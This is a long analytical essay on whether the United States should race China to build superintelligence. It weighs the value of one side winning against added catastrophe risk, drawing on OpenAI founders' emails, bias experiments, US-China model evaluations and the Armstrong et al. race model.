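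The loss might be smaller if much of this would stop once AI had removed material scarcity and outside threats. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear dissidents or police what people say. AI might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid disasters like the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Most people might then be prosperous and somewhat freer than Chinese citizens are today. Someone who expects this might put the loss at 0.1 or 0.2.

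However, authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control simply because they felt secure. Freedom of speech is also worth less if what people say cannot change anything. Some persecution has causes other than fear. A government that wants its minorities to adopt the majority's culture may still want this once it is rich and safe. Prosperity would probably reduce the loss, but it is hard to say by how much.

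Aschenbrenner also makes an argument that would hold even if the rival ruled kindly. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to recognise the interests of slaves, women and religious minorities, often after long public argument. Similar mistakes may remain undiscovered, for example in how people treat animals or might treat conscious machines. If a government permanently suppressed such arguments, people could live comfortably and still never correct these mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the philosopher Will MacAskill's term for a permanently suboptimal state, "mistopia".

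The preferred side could also lock in a bad regime. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about. Their safeguards depend partly on armies and security services needing many people to operate, and AI tools need far fewer. Fearon goes further and says that if AI gave its owner unlimited power, racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. In the worked example, if the preferred side had a 10% chance of locking in a regime just as bad as the rival's, the premium would fall from 0.1 to about 0.05.

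Elections, courts and a free press give Americans several chances to change course before anyone's power becomes permanent, and these checks are much weaker in China. But people who expect American AI to enrich a small group of owners may see less difference between an American win and a Chinese one. People also tend to favour their own side, so they should be wary of any estimate of the difference that seems obvious to them.

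### The next decades or the very long run

The premium also depends on how far ahead the judge looks. If only the next few decades count, it doesn't matter whether the rival's dominance would last beyond them, so the judge can leave out that probability and multiply the chance of domination by the loss over those decades. With a 40% chance of domination and a loss of 0.3, the premium is 0.12. What the Chinese government does today is a fairly good guide to how it would act over this period, since its leaders and institutions may not change much.

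The result also depends on whose lives count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish racing out of national self-interest from racing because a country's victory would be better for the world. An American who considers only the United States will mainly care whether the country could stay independent, and nuclear deterrence gives strong reason to expect that it could. Someone who gives everyone equal weight must also consider the Taiwanese and the Chinese.

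Over thousands or millions of years, a dictatorship that ends after 50 years makes almost no difference, so the premium depends almost entirely on lock-in. Today's policies are also a much poorer guide to outcomes that far ahead. If wealth and security would eventually make most lives good under either winner, the loss from lock-in might be only 0.05. A 20% chance of lock-in would then give a premium of 0.01.

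But the loss could be large even if life under the rival would be pleasant, because the best possible futures may be far better than a pleasant one. Suppose that only those futures are worth much, and that humanity has a 20% chance of reaching one if the preferred side wins, or if the rival wins without lock-in, but only a 10% chance under the rival's permanent rule. That rule would then halve the expected value of the future, a loss of 0.5, even though humanity would probably fall short in every case. With a 20% chance of lock-in, the premium is 0.1. If the chance of reaching one of the best futures under the rival's permanent rule were 18%, the loss would be 0.1 and the premium 0.02. So in the very long run, the premium depends heavily on small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

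Moral theories disagree about how much the distant future matters, but the judge has to use the same period for the rival's rule and for catastrophe. Someone who treats the rival's rule as permanent, but counts a catastrophe only as harm to people now alive, will make the premium much too large. The premium will be much too small if they count all the future generations that a catastrophe might prevent, but only the first few decades of a permanent dictatorship.

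## Why each side thinks it is the better winner

Someone who has estimated all three parts of the premium may still be biased towards their own side, as people tend to be. Their rival has often considered the same question and reached the opposite answer. If both claim that their own victory would be better for the world, at most one can be right, however sure they both feel. Both could be right if each meant only that winning would be better for itself, but that would give no one else a reason to support either side.

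The pattern is easiest to document among AI companies, because a lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders made many of their private emails public.

### How OpenAI and its rivals began

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. "If it's going to happen anyway," he added, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit, and a month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

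OpenAI's founders were confident that they had the moral advantage before they had built anything. On the day they announced OpenAI, Musk told the new staff that other organisations had far more people and resources, but that "we have right on our side". Two months later he wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence in the email for that description.

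In January 2016 an outside correspondent, whose name is blacked out, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". They dealt with the objection to openness, but neither considered in the exchange whether adding another contender might itself be dangerous.

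By 2017 the founders had begun to distrust one another for much the same reason. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a third co-founder, shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship", in the words of an email that Tech Emails lists among the court exhibits. But they also worried about how much control Musk wanted. According to notes that Shivon Zilis sent Musk that August, their one non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. In a September email, which Internal Tech Emails published in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever called the negotiations the "highest stakes conversation" he and Brockman had ever taken part in.

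OpenAI was founded so that Google would not come first, but within six years others wanted to beat OpenAI. Musk left and, in OpenAI's words, "started a competitor", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Other OpenAI executives, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had already left by then, founding Anthropic in 2021 with a mission centred on AI safety, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Anthropic's founders as researchers alarmed by how fast OpenAI was moving.

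The emails are not a neutral sample, since OpenAI published some of them to defend itself against Musk. They also do not show whether the founders' fears caused their ambitions or the other way round. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, a LessWrong post, suspects that without his complaint about Google's co-founder Larry Page, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors. The commenter thinks people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it much better than anyone else. That is a guess about character, and someone who sincerely thought a competitor was reckless might also start a company. But all of these founders had a personal interest in believing that the world needed their company.

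### Selling the race in Washington

Companies have a more obvious interest in the race between the United States and China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports that Scale had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and that Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

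Others stood to gain from weaker regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and relax copyright rules on training data.

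Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about how America can beat China, and each favors the policy that suits its business. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies may be sincere, and at least one may be right.

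Amodei has also changed his emphasis. In 2017 he warned that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2025, according to the Cairo Review's essay, which opposes the export controls, he was a staunch supporter of winning that race. He might reply that the race had started anyway. He has since called for a slowdown.

Financial interest doesn't prove insincerity. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money, and one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. But OpenAI's founders also worried about China in private. That July, after reading about Beijing's plans, Musk wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed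 completely and outlined a path for OpenAI that ended in a "government project".

Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic, though the article also criticises Anthropic. The article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view that American actors largely invented the Chinese race to superintelligence.

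### Experiments on taking sides

People favour their own side even without billions of dollars at stake. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 160 students the same file on a real motorcycle accident in Texas, in which the injured rider was suing a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to the role of plaintiff or defendant. The students then predicted what a judge would award and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that the plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and their fair settlements $17,709 more. These gaps are large relative to the award, which was $30,560. Each side also remembered more arguments in its own favour.

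A second experiment, published in 1995, examined when the bias arises. Some students learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their estimates. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the experiment was designed this way because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory with largely similar results.

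Americans and Chinese know which side they are on long before they read anything about AI, which makes it harder for them to judge the AI race fairly. Reading more may not help. In an experiment on wage bargaining, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information about the dispute made people's views of fairness more biased, and that strikes lasted longer when the two sides were more biased. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also found it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

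Warning people about the bias does not seem to reduce it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that people who had been told about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. The researchers tried this with 98 business students negotiating in pairs over the same accident. Without the list, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap fell to $4,676 and 4% failed to settle.

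Later results were less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar exercise to 468 law students and found that it reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but not in their views of what was fair. They had reworded the fairness question to invite a more personal judgement, which may have made that bias harder to remove. They also cite a study of practising lawyers in which the exercise did not make predictions about real cases more accurate. Its researchers suggested that people resist correction more when they have a real stake in the outcome.

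People also judge a proposal by who makes it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a street survey during the Cold War, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. About 90% reacted positively when told it came from Ronald Reagan, but only 44% did when told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Someone assessing the AI race could make the same mistake about a Chinese proposal for joint safety rules, and so underestimate both China's good faith and the chance of an agreement.

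### When the most optimistic contender decides

Even if nobody favoured their own side, the people who entered the race would tend to be those who had overestimated the benefits of entering. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several people want the same good outcome, any of them can take some step alone, and each estimates the step's value with some error. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, a harmful step will be taken even if only one of them mistakenly thinks it worthwhile.

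The problem grows with the number of people who can act. If a step is harmful and each person has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 19% with two people and 65% with ten.

Starting an AI company to be a safer winner is a step of this kind. Many people could have tried it, and those who did probably had the highest opinion of their own fitness or the lowest opinion of everyone else's. The curse also threatens a voluntary pause among companies, which may collapse as soon as the company most optimistic about racing leaves.

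Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position act less readily on their own judgement, for instance by pooling their opinions first or deferring to the group. That advice is harder to follow in the AI race because the contenders disagree about who should win. The 65% figure also overstates the problem if developers tend to make the same mistakes, and they may well do so, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff. The curse is also much weaker between two states than among ten companies. Still, a founder who notices that most well-informed people in the same position have declined to act should ask what those people know.

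### A biased belief can still be true

The obvious reply is that the preferred side could still be the better winner, since people can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. During the Second World War, physicists in Germany and in the Allied countries could each have thought that their own side should get the atomic bomb first, but few people today would conclude that it didn't matter which side did. If disagreement alone reduced the premium to zero, any rival could do that just by being confident.

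The court-case experiments also differ from the real race because the researchers assigned the roles at random and gave everyone the same file, so neither side had any special reason to think its case was better. The United States and China have different institutions, and anyone can use public evidence to compare their elections, courts and press. An American may value such checks because they grew up with them, but someone from elsewhere can still see whether they exist.

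The reply is weaker for companies. OpenAI did not yet exist when Altman and Musk decided that someone other than Google should build AGI first, so they were comparing DeepMind's supposed intentions with their own. By July 2017 Brockman was already planning to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit business the following year. Outsiders can now compare companies' conduct, such as whether they kept their safety promises or let independent evaluators test their systems, but the record is short and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

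Public evidence also settles only part of the premium. It can show that one government tolerates more criticism than another today, but not how either would behave with a power that no government has ever had. How they would use that power matters most, and it is also where the bias can most affect each side's judgment.

### Correcting the premium

Someone comparing the two sides can reduce the bias by asking what evidence would persuade a citizen of a third country, such as Brazil or Indonesia, that the preferred side should win. The courts' power to overrule a president might persuade that citizen, but the president's promise to use AI well probably would not, since the rival's leader can promise the same.

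Finding out what people in third countries think is better than imagining a neutral observer, because the students in the 1993 experiment were asked to imagine one and still disagreed by more than $17,000. Opinion polls from 2025 and 2026 are more useful than older ones, because views of both countries can change quickly with their leaders and policies. But most such polls measure general liking or trust, not views on who should control superintelligence. People in third countries are not entirely neutral either, since they may depend on one of the two for trade or protection. A poll is therefore better at showing that a preference is not shared abroad than at measuring how large the premium should be.

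The judge should also write out the rival's case in terms that its supporters would accept. An American might have to explain why many Chinese people credit their government with lifting them out of poverty and see the United States as the more aggressive power. This exercise resembles the list of weaknesses that helped the business students. But if Stark and Milyavsky's results carry over, it will help more with predictions, such as how likely the rival is to dominate, than with judgements of how bad the rival's rule would be.

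Any remaining bias is a reason to shrink the premium. Suppose the judge in the running example thinks there is an even chance that bias accounts for the whole difference between the two winners, so that a safe win by either side would be equally good. The premium then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Without a catastrophe, restraint is now worth 0.9 on average and racing 0.9375, so racing breaks even at a 13.6% risk of catastrophe. Racing is therefore the better choice only if it adds less than 3.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 7.7 before.

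Halving is only an example, and the right correction depends on why the judge might be wrong. If there is instead a 25% chance that the rival is the better winner by the same margin, the premium falls to about 0.29, which justifies up to 4.2 points of added risk from racing. If that chance is 50%, the premium is zero and no added risk is justified. A judge whose estimate already rests on evidence that convinces outsiders needs a smaller correction, because correcting for bias the evidence has already removed would count it twice.

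The same bias can affect the other numbers in the formula. Someone who thinks their own side would rule better will probably also think it more careful. For example, the earlier argument for racing against a careless rival assumed that the rival's catastrophe risk was 30%. If that risk is really 10%, racing lowers the overall danger only if the preferred side's risk stays below 10%, rather than 14%. The judge should therefore check the estimate of the rival's risk as carefully as the premium.

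## How much racing raises the chance of winning

However large the premium is, it can justify racing only if racing raises the chance of winning. A side whose chance is the same whether or not it races, be it 90% or 10%, gains nothing by racing, however dangerous its rival. People who argue for racing often cite the chance of winning itself, for instance by saying that China could well come first, but that doesn't show how much racing would change that chance.

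The running example assumes that racing raises the chance of winning from 60% to 75%. To decide whether a gain that large is realistic, the judge needs a way to convert months of lead into a probability of winning.

### From months of lead to a win chance

A contest function does this. A simple one is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L/6))

L is the preferred side's lead in months, negative if that side is behind. With no lead, each side has a 50% chance of winning. The leader can still lose, because a laboratory may find a better method or waste half a year on a bad one. The 6, which is invented like the other numbers in the example, sets how much such luck matters. With a larger number, each month of lead would matter less.

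The table shows what happens if the preferred side loses two months through restraint. In the last column, the premium is still 0.5 and the catastrophe risk under restraint is still 10%.

| Lead under racing | Win chance under racing | Win chance under restraint | Points lost | Risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42% | 8 | 5.0 points |
| 6 months | 73% | 66% | 7 | 3.7 points |
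| 8 months | 79% | 73% | 6 | 3.0 points |
| 12 months | 88% | 84% | 4 | 1.9 points |

Gaining two months helps most when the contenders are level. A side that is 12 months behind raises its chance of winning by only 4 percentage points if it closes the gap by two months. Because it is behind, though, it could accept 3.1 percentage points of added catastrophe risk to do so.

On this function, the running example's 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 2.4 months, and its 75% chance to a lead of 6.6 months. Racing would therefore have to extend the lead by more than four months, which would be hard for laboratories that are already working fast.

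### How far ahead the United States is

The clearest American advantage is in computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. He also cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without chip smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China directly, about twice as much. Washington has since allowed some sales of the H200 but tightened the rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,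 published in November 2026.

Evaluators can also compare the models themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated so far. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated ability with a method from educational testing, which considers which questions a model answers correctly and how hard they are. It found that the model was eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5, and that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about that much. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference in scores was small on well-known public tests and large on some less familiar ones. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44%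 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

The next Chinese model did a little better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. At cyber attacks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, seemed closer still. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, wrote that it typically matched or trailed the leading American models on standard benchmarks, but he suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to those benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) fit his suspicion. In a simulated 32-step attack on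 a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes tested only cyber skills, on a small set of tasks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. In July 2026 AISI reported that the open models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The figure doesn't measure how far China lags the United States. Both of the open models in the comparison were Chinese, but a Chinese company may keep a better model to itself, and American companies publish open models too. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber skills.

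Some evidence suggests a much smaller gap. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put it at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on a single benchmark, and it can't be converted into months. When the best models already answer most questions correctly, a few points may represent a lot of progress. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might widen to nine months as Chinese laboratories lost access to rented chips. It also cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate that six to seven months separated GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

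An American lead of six to eight months therefore seems a fair estimate for released models, though four or nine would not be surprising. This is shorter than the one to two years that Alexander infers from computing power, perhaps because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. The estimate measures how long ago an American model could first do what a Chinese model does now, and China may take longer to match the newest American models. It also excludes models that either country's laboratories have kept private.

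If the lead is eight months, the contest function gives the United States a 79% chance of winning. Slowing down by two months would lower that chance by 6 percentage points, and slowing down by all eight would lower it by 29. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The contest function has no point at which a lead becomes large enough either. Each additional month of lead raises the chance of winning, but by a shrinking amount for a side that is already ahead.

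### What safety rules would cost

To test the claim that AI regulation would hand the race to China, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimates the cost of the rules that American legislators were debating, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and check whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. Alexander supposes that the checks would cost a company $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1%, and he allows another 1% for the next round of rules. With that 2% loss, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

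If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the loss is three to six days. Under the contest function, this lowers the chance of winning by about half a percentage point or less for a side that is eight months ahead.

Alexander sympathises with the safety movement and may have underestimated the cost of its demands. He considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and rules added 20% to training costs. The advantage would fall from tenfold to 8.3-fold, equivalent to losing one to two months, which would matter in a close race. He argues that people who worry about such losses should worry far more about chip exports, and his own figures support this. By the same conversion, a fall from a tenfold advantage to a twofold one would be equivalent to losing 8 to 17 months.

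He also concedes that some rules could do more damage. He says China plans to stay a year or two behind in models and win by putting AI to work in factories, drones and missile systems. Rules that discourage businesses from using AI would then hurt more than rules for developers. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and companies that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year.

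Other rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Many safety advocates also want chips to reveal their location, which would make them harder to smuggle.

Alexander's calculation is narrower than its title suggests. It covers the cost of paperwork and testing, but restraint may mean waiting months until researchers understand a system better. A rule that made a company wait three months could shorten its lead by three months, even if the tests were cheap. Alexander gives good reason to doubt that passing the current bills would mean losing the race, but his 1 to 2% is not an estimate of how much restraint would slow a company down.

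### Leaks and replies

A sprint brings the racer's own work forward, but it adds to the lead only if the rival does not move forward too. Suppose that racing saves the preferred side m months, that the rival picks up a share s of this progress, and that it also speeds up by a months in reply. Then:

added lead = m(1 − s) − a

In the running example, racing adds 4.2 months to the lead. If half of that gain leaks to the rival, the chance of winning rises from 60% to only 68%, and the added risk that racing can justify falls from 7.7 percentage points to 4.3. If the rival also speeds up by one month, the chance of winning reaches 64% and the justifiable added risk is 2.3 points. If the rival's response cancels the whole gain, racing adds danger without raising the chance of winning. This can also happen in a race model when both sides choose their best strategies.

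Besides stealing models, rivals can learn from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. Even knowing that an approach works saves them from trying ones that don't. According to Tom's Hardware, many observers think Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, though several of the laboratories deny this. American companies are making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and watching for suspicious use.

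The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on standard benchmarks than on cyber attacks. A model trained on another model's answers may not have learned to carry out long, unfamiliar tasks.

Copying alone can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. If China keeps up mainly by copying, its progress would speed up or slow down with America's. The United States would then be less likely to lose than China's lag of six to eight months suggests. Relying on this would be dangerous, because Chinese engineers also make advances of their own, and a laboratory that has caught up by copying may find the next method itself.

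Better security and stricter export controls can lengthen the lead without reducing safety work. Anyone who credits racing with the resulting increase in the chance of winning will overestimate its benefit and accept too much risk.

### Whether China is racing

The calculation so far has assumed that the rival is also trying to build superintelligence. If the Chinese government is not, the United States would probably come first even if it held back, and racing could add little to its chance of winning.

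Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, found that AI was one of many priorities for the Chinese Communist Party, which seemed interested mostly in particular applications. Mateusz also relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the USCC called for a Manhattan Project without citing evidence that Beijing was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. China's later policy looks similar, with the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan setting targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030.

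China's handling of chips also suggests that it is planning for a long race. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, apparently to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably take every good chip it could get. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that China's leaders would not accept being a year or two behind if they thought superintelligence was near. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips, which Tom's Hardware describes, is harder to interpret, because the company may be unable to get enough of Nvidia's.

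As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They added that it might feel compelled to start if the narrative of a race became widely accepted.

None of this is proof, because a secret programme would leave few public traces. Alexander names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as an exception to the general disbelief in superintelligence. Companies can also race without orders from their government, as the American ones did. And a country only six to eight months behind could soon become a serious contender if its leaders decided to race.

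Suppose the judge thinks China is equally likely to race whatever the United States does or to race only in reply. In the first case, the running example's numbers apply. In the second, the United States would have an 85% chance of winning under restraint, and racing would lower this to 75% because China would then race too. Averaged over the two cases, racing raises the win chance from 72.5% to 75%, which can justify only 1.3 percentage points of added risk. If the judge were sure that China would race only in reply, racing would reduce the win chance, and no premium could justify any added risk.

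### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has raced before against rivals that were much weaker than it believed. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to civilians, who continued it on a small scale. The Manhattan Project began in earnest that year and came to employ more than 100,000 people.

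In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project had other purposes by then, and it continued without a rival. One of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, resigned after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

Fear of a missile gap began when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was probably four. The United States had more than that, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force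 later in the decade, though historians disagree about how much it was responding to the American buildup.

The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, had made some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying about China to past cases like this, in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. Qian thinks Americans now make similar mistakes about Chinese AI, such as treating an ambition China has announced as something it has already achieved.

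Two cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong, and analysts sometimes underestimate a rival instead. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953. The Soviets tested one that August, helped by designs that spies had taken from Los Alamos. Today's analysts have better evidence of what their rival can do, because they can download and test many Chinese models, but China's intentions are about as hard to know as Soviet plans were.

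### If AI speeds up its own development

An intelligence explosion would make the case for racing much stronger. Suppose automated researchers make progress ten times as fast as before, and the United States puts them to work two months before China does. By the time China starts, the United States will have made progress that would once have taken 20 months. Computing power would also matter more, since each automated researcher needs chips to run on. Published methods would have less time to spread, although anyone who stole the model behind the automated researchers would get them too.

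In early 2025, Mateusz objected that nobody knew what conditions such a process needs, where its limits lie, or whether it could produce a decisive advantage soon enough to justify a national project. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this process were arguably visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. Their role makes some acceleration more likely, but it does not show that progress will become ten times as fast.

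An acceleration would make a small lead more likely to bring dominance, which raises the premium. It might also leave less time for luck to overturn a lead, which makes the contest function steeper. If the 6 in the function becomes a 2, falling from parity to two months behind lowers the chance of winning by 23 percentage points instead of 8.

With a steeper function, however, a two-month delay would lower the chance of winning by only 3 points instead of 6 for a side that is eight months ahead, because a six-month lead would be almost safe. A six-month delay would lower it by 25 points instead of 21. A steeper function therefore strengthens the case against a long delay but weakens the case against a short one, provided that the lead is real. If the United States believed it was eight months ahead but was really ahead by two, a two-month delay would lower its chance of winning by 23 points.

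## How rivalry and enmity lower safety in the basic race model

In the running example, racing adds about four months to the preferred side's lead, but the rival may speed up in response. So far we have assumed the size of that response. A race model derives it by having each contender choose how much safety to give up, knowing that the others face the same choice. Armstrong and colleagues built such a model in *Racing to the Precipice*, also published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Other researchers still start from it. Gan, for example, cites it for its central point, that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

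### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

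The payoffs use the same scale as the premium, so another team's safe win is worth 1 − e. Here, though, e is the teams' own enmity toward each other, and the model sets it equal for every team.

The number μ is how much capability counts toward a team's score relative to skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team with the highest possible capability and complete precautions scores 0, the same as a team with no capability and no precautions, so skipping precautions can make up for any lack of capability. If μ is 5, skipping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

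Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. Teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. How far they cut safety depends on what they know about one another.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the no-information case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew what people and money they had, but not how hard advanced AI would be to build or which approach would work. Without information about capability, all n teams face the same choice, so they choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

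If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This holds for any number of teams, because with more rivals there are more to overtake, but each is less likely to be the one that would have won. Winning is worth s to the team and an equally safe rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.

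The cut also has a cost. If the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium, the benefit and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take complete precautions.

Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, both start at a safety of 0.8. A team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so both cut. If they start at 0.3, a team would gain only 0.003 from the same cut and still lose 0.005, so both add precautions. From either start, they settle at 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%. If e is 0.5, beating the rival matters half as much, and the gain from cutting doesn't exceed the loss even at complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

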